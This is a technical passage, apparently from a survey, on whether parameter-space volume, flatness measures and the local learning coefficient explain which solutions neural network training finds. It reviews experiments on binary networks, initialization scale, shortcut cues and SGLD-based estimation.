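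Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the negative evidence came from tiny training sets and the positive evidence from larger ones. They tested training set sizes in between, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. Their base model had about 76,000 weights, which gives too many settings to list, so they estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm.

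The algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks that get A training images and Q test images right. A plain random walk through the settings would spend nearly all its time where networks are most numerous. Wang–Landau discourages the walk from returning to places it has already visited:

1. Set the estimate g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and choose a factor f larger than 1.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new pair (A′, Q′).
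3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply g by f for the pair where the walk now stands, and add one to a tally of visits to that pair.
5. When the tally is nearly even across all pairs, clear it, replace f with its square root, and continue until f is almost exactly 1.

If 900 networks belong to one pair and 100 to another, an unweighted walk visits the first pair nine times as often as the second. The visits become even only when the estimates also have a nine-to-one ratio, so even visits are a sign that the estimates have the right proportions. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The slowest case took 645 hours.

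They then found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The number of networks falls so quickly on either side of this value that one drawn at random would almost certainly land close to it. The table compares this value with the test accuracy reached by training the base model on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which both have ten classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
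|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent over random sampling shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more with more data, which would explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training image at each step, so it has no batch noise. It usually did better than SGD, so batch noise cannot be the main source of the advantage over random sampling.

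A theoretical result also suggests that volume helps generalization only when there is enough data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a large network of width W and depth D, with parameters drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the probability of error on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of examples. This is because a small network can be embedded in a large one in an enormous number of ways, so its function occupies a large volume of parameter space. The bound is informative only when n is large compared with wdWD, and it does not address gradient descent.

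### What the remaining gap implies

In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy gap between trained and randomly sampled networks narrowed with more data but did not close. With 600 training images, the trained networks were still 5.4 to 13.5 points more accurate across three architectures and two datasets. The gap narrowed in all twelve comparisons between 30 and 300 images, but widened again in four of them between 300 and 600. Some of the narrowing may come from both methods approaching 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the randomly sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained by gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, although on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

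The counts drop so steeply away from the peak at 75.0% that networks with 88.5% accuracy, a gap of 13.5 points, must make up a tiny fraction of those that fit the data. Gradient descent still finds them routinely, so their volume can't be used as a direct estimate of how often training runs reach them. Volume may still be a rough guide to which broad kinds of solution are likely, especially with plenty of data, and Mingard and colleagues' results with 10,000 images are consistent with this. Pakman and colleagues used no more than 600 images and only two-valued weights, so it remains open whether the gap vanishes in ordinary networks.

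Using volume to predict a choice between mechanisms is riskier. Every experiment in this dispute scored networks by accuracy on familiar kinds of input, and none counted the parameter settings that implement each of two rival rules. Pakman and colleagues add that "generalizing well" is not a property of a region of parameter space, since it depends on the test data. In the bracket task, for example, Equal-Count has the same volume whether the designer wanted Equal-Count or Nested. Pakman and colleagues attribute the volume advantage to random networks' bias towards simple functions.

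### Whether training forgets its starting point

If the volumes at the start of training decide the outcome, some trace of the starting distribution should survive training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) looked for this trace by varying the scale of the initial weights. They trained nine-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds at each of 25 scales and measured how much average test accuracy changed between scales.

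With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, SGD's results depended strongly on the scale of the initial weights. Average test accuracy ranged over 26.5 points, from about 85% for the smallest initial weights to about 59% for the largest, although training accuracy always exceeded 99.5%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread almost unchanged. Under the same conditions, Adam's spread was 4.3 points. A standard SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

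A network with two parameters shows why training longer doesn't help. The network outputs a·b·x and its target is x, so every solution has ab = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so the solution it reaches depends on where it starts. Starting from a = b = 0.5 leads to a = b = 1, while starting from a = 2 and b = 0 leads to about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² towards zero, and large or noisy steps also change it, but more slowly.

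Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on quantities that accumulate during training, not on training time. For weight decay, the quantity is the decay strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates. The spread was still 17.4 points when this quantity was 0.94, but under one point when it was 4.7. For SGD without weight decay, the quantity is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, which stays very small when the learning rate is low.

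The settings that preserved the influence of the starting scale were the ones that generalized unreliably. Das and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the distribution of functions at the start. Their averages over seeds show only that training removes the influence of the initial weights' scale. Individual starting points can still matter, as they did in the bracket task.

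### When noise selects a basin

Ning Yang and colleagues studied when a training run settles into one basin. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD, saved copies along the way, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise, a copy descends into whichever basin it is already in, so its endpoint shows which basin SGD was in when the copy was saved.

Copies from early in training ended in sharper valleys (where the loss rises quickly on either side) and had higher test loss than later copies. Copies from after a certain point all made nearly the same mistakes on test images, which suggests that SGD had stopped moving between valleys. This "freezing" usually happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. A higher learning rate or smaller batches delayed freezing and led to flatter solutions, though test accuracy changed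 only slightly in this small task.

Ning Yang and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. Both valleys become flatter as training proceeds, and the barrier between them grows. At any fixed stage, more noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley because it makes crossing easier in both directions. But more noise also lets the run keep crossing until a later stage, when the preference is stronger, and this second effect is larger. The share of runs that end in each valley therefore depends on the shape of the landscape when crossing stops, which the volumes of the finished solutions do not measure.

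## Flatness and the volume of parameter space around a solution

Ning Yang and colleagues found that SGD tends to settle in the flatter of two valleys, where the loss rises more slowly as the parameters move away from the bottom. If flat and sharp solutions used different mechanisms, flatness could help predict which mechanism training produces. Testing this requires a definition of flatness, and researchers use several that can give different answers about which solution is flatter.

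### The Hessian and measures of flatness

Most definitions of flatness start from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in parameter i changes as parameter j changes. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the Hessian determines how the loss rises for small steps. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A step of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λr²/2.

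For example, the loss 2x² + y²/2 has its minimum at x = y = 0, with Hessian eigenvalues of 4 along x and 1 along y. A step of 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.02 along x and by 0.005 along y. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) discusses four common ways to reduce the shape of the loss around a minimum to one number.

| Measure | What it captures | Value in the example |
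|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | 4 |
| Trace (sum of the eigenvalues) | Average rise in loss under small random noise | 5 |
| Worst loss within a radius | Largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Volume | Size of the connected region where the loss stays below 0.02 | 0.063 |

A second minimum with eigenvalues of 3 and 3 would be flatter than this one as measured by the largest eigenvalue but sharper as measured by the trace. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) notes that flatness still has no agreed definition.

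Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave an influential reason in 1997 to expect flat solutions to generalize. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarizes it, a flat minimum tolerates imprecise parameters, so it takes fewer bits to describe and is simpler in that sense. Suppose a parameter lies between 0 and 1. If the loss stays low over an interval of width 1/8, three bits specify the parameter closely enough, while an interval of width 1/1,024 requires ten. With a million such parameters, the flat solution takes seven million fewer bits to describe. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat in each parameter.

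Another intuition is that the loss on new examples is a slightly distorted version of the training loss, and a small distortion should raise the loss less at the bottom of a wide valley than a narrow one.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed that a network's sharpness can change without any change in the function it computes. The two-parameter network from the discussion of starting points is an example. Its parameters are u and v, and its loss is (uv − 1)²/2. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have uv = 1, so the network computes the same function at both, with zero loss. Wherever uv = 1, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². The largest eigenvalue is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Raising v by 0.01 increases the loss from zero to 0.00005 at the first point and to 0.005 at the second.

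Larger networks have the same freedom if they use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output unchanged. For a network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero.

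Volume has a different problem: the low-loss region around every such minimum has infinite volume, so by this measure all minima are equally flat. In the toy example, the loss stays below 0.005 wherever uv is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip gets narrower as u grows, but its area is 0.46 between u = 1 and u = 10, and each further tenfold increase in u adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite.

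The objection matters more because training does not always pick the most balanced version of a function. Gradient descent with very small steps can end at (1, 1) or at about (2.06, 0.49), depending on where it starts, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 at the first endpoint and 4.47 at the second. SGD's noise can remove this dependence on the starting point, but it does not always lead to flatter solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a solvable model whose solutions range from flat to arbitrarily sharp. In that model, SGD selects a single level of sharpness, and it reliably selects the flattest solution when the uncertainty in the labels is the same in every direction. A difference in raw sharpness between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they use different mechanisms.

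### Correcting for scale

Adaptive sharpness avoids the problem by moving each parameter in proportion to its size. Increasing both parameters by 10% gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 at (1, 1) and 11 × 0.11 = 1.21 at (10, 0.1), so the loss rises to 0.022 at both points. Multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of its two parameters makes the same correction. Every entry then equals 1 at both points, so the largest eigenvalue is 2. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that rescaling the parameters never changes adaptive sharpness if it preserves the function.

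Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, propose a broader correction that divides the Hessian by the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as its parameters move. In theory, the result is the same under any smooth change of parameters that preserves the function. They report that this measure tracks generalization on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than raw sharpness does. Their practical version is only approximately invariant because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The exact version has trouble with the symmetry it should handle, because moving along the curve uv = 1 changes no prediction. This gives the Fisher matrix a zero eigenvalue, so the matrix has no inverse.

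### Whether corrected sharpness predicts generalization

Adaptive sharpness, which removes the dependence on scale, is still not a reliable predictor of test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues first ranked 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by adaptive sharpness and by test error, which ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when they are reversed, was close to zero or negative.

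They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model of images and text, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The flatter versions did consistently worse on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image. Flatness may not be the cause, because higher learning rates were associated with flatter solutions and also overwrite more of the features that CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset.

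The result most relevant to mechanisms comes from the 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 50 of them and found that the correlation between sharpness and test error never exceeded 0.04, even on an unfamiliar test where the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Juneja and colleagues had found two groups in the same set of networks by measuring loss barriers between pairs, so comparing pairs could partly reveal a difference that sharpness did not.

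A simple model shows why no single measure of flatness works everywhere. Suppose a network's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, where each weight is the product of two parameters. With a suitable correction for scale, the average rise in loss under small noise is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the worst-case rise is proportional to the largest absolute value. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) are then flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because their sum is 1 rather than 2, but less flat in the worst case, because their largest value is 1 rather than 0.5. The average is the better guide if the true rule uses only a few inputs, and the worst case is better if it uses many, so a researcher would have to know which kind of rule is correct before choosing a measure.

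Results since then have been mixed. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a rescaling-invariant measure of how evenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread correlates strongly with generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that weight decay and altered copies of the training images often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization. It also found that a tighter boundary between two classes can increase sharpness even when the network generalizes perfectly. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that, for GPT-2 models trained with AdamW, greater classical sharpness correlated strongly with a smaller gap between training and test loss.

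The most favourable recent evidence comes from combining sharpness with a second quantity. One reason to combine them is that a rescaling that lowers sharpness often makes the parameters larger (*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, 2026). In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity. That network should have the smaller gap between test and training loss. The contradiction rate is the share of pairs in which it doesn't, so measures unrelated to generalization would score about 50%.

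Cheng and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the parameters or by the size of the network's outputs. They measured sharpness by either the scale-corrected curvature at the solution or the average rise in loss after adding noise to each parameter, with a standard deviation of half the parameter's size.

| Networks | Parameter size, curvature | Parameter size, large noise | Output size, curvature | Output size, large noise |
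|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The first three rows are image classifiers without batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network. Large noise helped greatly for two of them, which suggests that curvature at a single point misses much of the valley's shape. No measure worked well for the WideResNets. Output size did well even with curvature at a point, so flatness may matter less than the low rates suggest. Larger outputs increase the loss from each mistake, which would widen the gap whatever mechanism the network used. All these tests used familiar kinds of images.

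### Estimating local volume

Volume takes in the whole neighbourhood of a solution, including regions far from the bottom of the valley. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, describes a way to estimate the local volume in which a network's behaviour stays nearly the same. The neighbourhood consists of settings whose outputs differ from the original's by an average KL divergence below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The divergence must also stay below the cutoff all along the straight line back to the original. For a network with n parameters, the basic estimate works as follows:

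1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
3. Repeat for many directions, average the values of rⁿ, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The parameters can move any distance in some directions without changing the outputs, for example by changing the weight on a pixel that is blank in every test image, so the unweighted volume would be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each parameter setting by its probability under the initialization distribution. The local volume is then the probability that a random initialization falls in the neighbourhood.

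The basic estimate is almost always far too small. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit along half its axes and 10 units along the rest. A random direction points partly along every axis, and the short axes keep the distance r to the boundary close to 1.41 in nearly every case. The true volume is that of a ball with radius √10, or about 3.16, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁵⁰. Averaging over all directions would give the correct volume, because the rare directions that line up with the long axes have enormous values of rⁿ, but no practical sample includes them.

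Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by tilting the random directions towards those in which the network is less sensitive, then correcting for the uneven sampling. With the ideal tilt, every direction in the ellipsoid example would give the exact volume. For large networks they take the tilt from the Adam optimizer, which already keeps a running average of each parameter's squared slope. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so a larger estimate is almost certainly better. But nobody knows how far the best estimates fall short of the true volume.

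For Pythia 31M, a small language model with roughly 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits per parameter. The volume fell throughout training, as one would expect if a network needs a longer description as it learns more.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary network with one trained to generalize badly. Both were ConvNeXt image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, but they "poisoned" the second by also rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume. The difference appeared even when they measured volume only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first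 only held back its learning, since its early losses were worse on every set of images. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary new images and on the set used for poisoning moved sharply apart. Because the poisoned network had to learn extra wrong answers, the experiment shows that volume can reveal additional memorized information, but it did not compare two natural rules that fit the same data.

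Restricting the neighbourhood to straight lines also weakens the rescaling objection. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) calculated in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that in the uv example, the region within straight-line reach has the same area at every point on the curve uv = 1. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) stretches the region tenfold in one direction and squeezes it tenfold in the other. In a real network, the stretching and squeezing cancel only if the two layers have the same number of weights. Otherwise, by Dinh and colleagues' calculation, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α changes the volume by a factor of α raised to the first layer's number of weights minus the second's. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights, doubling them and halving the next layer's would multiply the volume by about 10³⁰¹. Fan and colleagues correct for this by measuring distances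 relative to the size of each layer's weights.

### Sharp solutions that training rarely finds

Fan and colleagues used local volume to study why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that a large dataset would. They trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST images, then measured the volume of parameter settings around each network that kept the loss below 0.1 on the same 60 images. Every network fitted those 60 images, so all of them solved the small problem. The networks trained on only 60 images had far larger volumes than those trained on 60,000, but their test accuracy was 67.5% instead of 97.7%. Sharp solutions that generalize well therefore exist even when data are scarce, but gradient descent does not find them.

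More data makes such solutions easier to reach by ruling out competing solutions. When Fan and colleagues added images to the loss, the losses of networks trained on few images soon exceeded the threshold, so their volumes fell to zero. The volumes of networks trained on larger datasets usually shrank too, but stayed above zero. At each dataset size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the solution that training reached had the largest volume of those compared. On MNIST, the greatest distance a network could move before its loss reached the threshold was proportional to the number of training images raised to the power −0.18. With 1,000 times more data, this distance falls to 28% of its former value. Because the network has about 235,000 parameters, its volume shrinks by a factor of roughly 10¹²⁹⁰⁰⁰.

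Whether a sharper solution generalizes better depends on what made it sharper. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set led to solutions with noticeably smaller volumes and worse generalization. Fan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the worst loss in a neighbourhood instead of the loss at one point. It found solutions with larger volumes and modestly better test accuracy. Flatter solutions thus tended to be better when only the training method changed, but adding correctly labelled data made solutions both sharper and better.

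The pattern did not hold on two tasks, separating points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, training sometimes reached solutions with smaller volumes than others that fitted the same examples. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may together take up more volume than a few large ones, though they did not count the regions. On these tasks, their estimates also varied about as much between seeds as between dataset sizes.

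During grokking on modular arithmetic, local volume fell steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reported that generalizing solutions occupy more volume in total. Both findings can be true if there are many generalizing solutions, each with little volume around it, so a measurement around one trained network cannot show how common its mechanism is.

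### When several cues predict the label

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested more directly whether training prefers flatter and more abundant solutions. They trained networks on small pictures of simple shapes with three class labels. Colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together in the training set, so a network could identify a class from any of the four cues. For example, one class might contain only small red squares at one angle.

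The test pictures combined the cues in every possible way. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% when colour determines the correct answer and 33.3% when any other cue does. Scimeca and colleagues trained three architectures (a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer) from ten random initializations each. All three strongly preferred colour, with scores near 100%. The ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was no longer informative, the networks preferred scale. On photographs of faces, they preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, though less strongly. The random seed affected the results much less than in the bracket task.

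Training almost never produced a network that relied on orientation. To get one, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20s on pictures with every combination of cues, labelling the pictures by one cue at a time. Each of these networks also fits the original training set, so they could compare the networks on the same loss. Along two random directions, the loss formed a wide, flat valley around the colour solution and a narrower one around the orientation solution. They compared plots and did not measure sharpness numerically.

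They then moved each network a random distance from its solution, retrained it on the original data for 50 passes and checked which cue it used. Networks that started at the colour solution kept using colour even after large moves. The others gradually switched to colour as the moves grew. Scimeca and colleagues treated the distance at which a network stopped using its original cue as the size of that cue's basin of attraction. They also connected pairs of solutions with curves along which the loss stayed near zero. On the curve from the colour solution to the orientation solution, networks relied on colour until close to the orientation end.

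Their explanation is that simple cues have more solutions in parameter space, so training is more likely to find one. To estimate a cue's complexity, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn its labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Rank by preference | Rank by basin size | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
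| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

Complexity matches the order of preference exactly, while basin size swaps two cues, putting shape ahead of scale. One swapped pair is little evidence, but it gives no reason to think basin size is the better explanation. The basin test also depends on where training goes, so its result partly reflects the preference it is meant to explain. The length of one curve, or the distance to one change of cue, is also a poor substitute for volume in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

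Scimeca and colleagues found that flatness accompanies the preference for colour, but they did not vary flatness separately from the cue, so their experiments don't show that it causes the preference. If flatness caused the preference, a training method that seeks flat solutions should make reliance on colour more common, as long as the preference is weak enough to leave room for an increase, and a method that tolerates sharp solutions should make it rarer.

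Even an accurate measurement of volume would leave part of the preference unexplained. Scherlis and Belrose express the odds between two kinds of solution as the ratio of their volumes under the initial distribution, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly training concentrates networks in each. If colour solutions had 1,000 times the volume of orientation solutions, but training concentrated networks ten times more strongly in the orientation solutions, training would still reach colour solutions 100 times as often. If the concentration ratio were 10,000, it would reach orientation solutions ten times as often. Nobody has measured both factors for two cues that fit the same data.

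## The local learning coefficient

Which of two solutions has the larger volume can depend on the loss cutoff. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the cutoff tightens, so no single cutoff has to be chosen. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. The theory also gives a reason to expect one solution over another with equal loss, because the one with the lower LLC gains posterior probability as the data grow.

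### How volume shrinks with the loss tolerance

Suppose a network has one parameter w and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), which shrinks more slowly as ε approaches 0.

| Tolerance ε | Interval for w² | Interval for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
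| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The LLC, written λ, is the exponent of ε in these formulas, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Wang and Murfet also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to go from a setting within some small tolerance to one within half that tolerance. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, which is about 1.41 for w² and 1.19 for w⁴.

With more parameters, the volume is roughly c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1) for small ε, where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of the loss a²b², which is zero along two crossing lines. The area with loss below ε is on the order of √ε·log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. In simpler cases, m is 1 and the logarithm disappears. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2, the highest possible value with d parameters. A separate direction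 in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

The Hessian can show that a valley is flatter than a parabola, but not how much flatter. The second derivative at the minimum is zero for w⁴, for w⁶ (which has an LLC of 1/6), and for a parameter that never affects the loss. Yet the intervals where the loss stays within one millionth of its minimum have lengths of 0.06, 0.2 and infinity, respectively. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the usual formula for volume divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, so it fails when any eigenvalue is zero. Neural networks almost always have such eigenvalues.

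The rescaling objection also doesn't apply to the LLC. In the earlier network with loss (uv − 1)²/2, the LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because near each point the loss grows quadratically away from the curve uv = 1 and is zero along it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) proves that the LLC is unchanged under a very general class of reparameterizations.

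Because of this invariance, the losses w² and 100w² have the same LLC, although the second valley is ten times narrower at every tolerance. Solutions with equal LLCs can also behave differently. In the toy network with loss (a + b − 1)², every solution has an LLC of 1/2, including the two that output 0.5 and 1.1 on the same unfamiliar input.

### Free energy and the posterior

As before, a region's posterior probability is proportional to the sum of the prior density times exp(−n·L) over its settings. The free energy F of the region is minus the natural logarithm of that sum, so a more probable region has a lower free energy. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions and for large n,

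F = n·L(w\*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where w\* is the solution at the bottom of the region.

The first two terms follow from the definition of the LLC. A setting whose loss is 1/n above the minimum has 37% of the weight of a setting at the minimum, and settings with much higher loss contribute almost nothing. The sum is therefore roughly exp(−n·L(w\*)) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. That volume is about (1/n)^λ, so minus the logarithm of the sum is roughly n·L(w\*) + λ·log n.

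Subtracting the free energies of two solutions A and B gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of A:

log odds ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

If the losses are equal, the first term is zero and the solution with the lower LLC has the higher posterior probability. With a million examples, log n is 13.8. If A's LLC is lower by 10, the log odds in favour of A are about 138, which means odds of roughly 10⁶⁰ to 1.

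A tiny difference in loss can cancel this advantage. If A's loss is higher by 0.00014 per example, the first term is about −140 and the odds are close to even. A classifier's loss rises by that much if it gives each correct label a probability of 0.89987 instead of 0.9.

"Equally good" therefore has to mean something much stricter than passing a loss threshold. Under the earlier threshold of 0.05, classifiers with losses of 0.010 and 0.047 counted as equally good. Over a million examples, that gap of 0.037 would add 37,000 to the log odds in favor of the better classifier, and the worse one would need an LLC about 2,700 lower to make up for it. The standard also gets stricter with more data. An LLC advantage of 10 offsets a loss difference of 0.069 per example when n is 1,000, but only 0.00014 when n is a million.

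The preferred solution can change as the amount of data grows. If one solution has an LLC that is 10 lower but a loss that is 0.001 higher, the formula favours it up to about 117,000 examples and the other solution after that. Wang and Murfet suggest that a similar trade-off may explain why some agents learn a simple, unintended goal.

The LLC, λ, also helps predict generalization. With n training examples, the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the posterior's averaged predictions is about λ/n. This formula applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. As Levine notes, the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut.

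### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Mathematicians can calculate the LLC exactly for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, researchers use an estimator from Edmund Lau and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights w\* and record the loss.
2. Take many small steps. Each step combines the slope of the loss on a random batch, random noise, and a pull back towards w\* of strength γ.
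3. Average the loss over the settings visited, subtract the starting loss, and multiply by nβ.

This sampler is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The number β sets how strongly the loss keeps the samples near the bottom of the valley. Multiplying by nβ works because nβ also determines the samples' average loss. Without the pull, this average is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, so multiplying by nβ gives the correct LLCs, 1/2 and 1/4.

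The pull towards w\* keeps the samples local, but it also distorts the estimate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a formula for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature μ adds ½·nβμ/(γ + nβμ) to the estimate, which approaches 1/2 only when nβμ is much larger than γ. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500 on the bracket task. With those values, the formula gives about 0.14 at the point (1, 1) of the uv network and 0.48 at (10, 0.1). The true LLC is 1/2 at both points, so the estimate can depend on the scale of the parameters even when the LLC doesn't.

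When Cullen and colleagues changed only γ and the sampler's step size, their LLC estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates are comparable only when the sampler settings are the same. But the same settings may not suit two different networks. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings carried over from another network gave an estimate of 157 ± 57, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which a true LLC cannot be.

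Estimates may be negative because the network has not reached a local minimum of the loss. With a million examples and the theoretically recommended β of 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so a starting loss that is 0.001 too high lowers the estimate by about 72. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies this problem on the losses u² and u²v² by adding a hidden constant and random noise to the measured loss.

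Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row, and their LLCs can be calculated exactly. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed at the step sizes where it was accurate. Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, where the parameters can vary the most while the loss stays low. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each parameter worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions correctly more often, though they overestimated the LLC at less degenerate solutions.

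Estimates of the local learning coefficient in a language model can't be checked against an exact value. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values in language models without any obvious warning. They also note that existing convergence proofs for these samplers rely on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks, so nobody has yet explained why local sampling works as well as it does.

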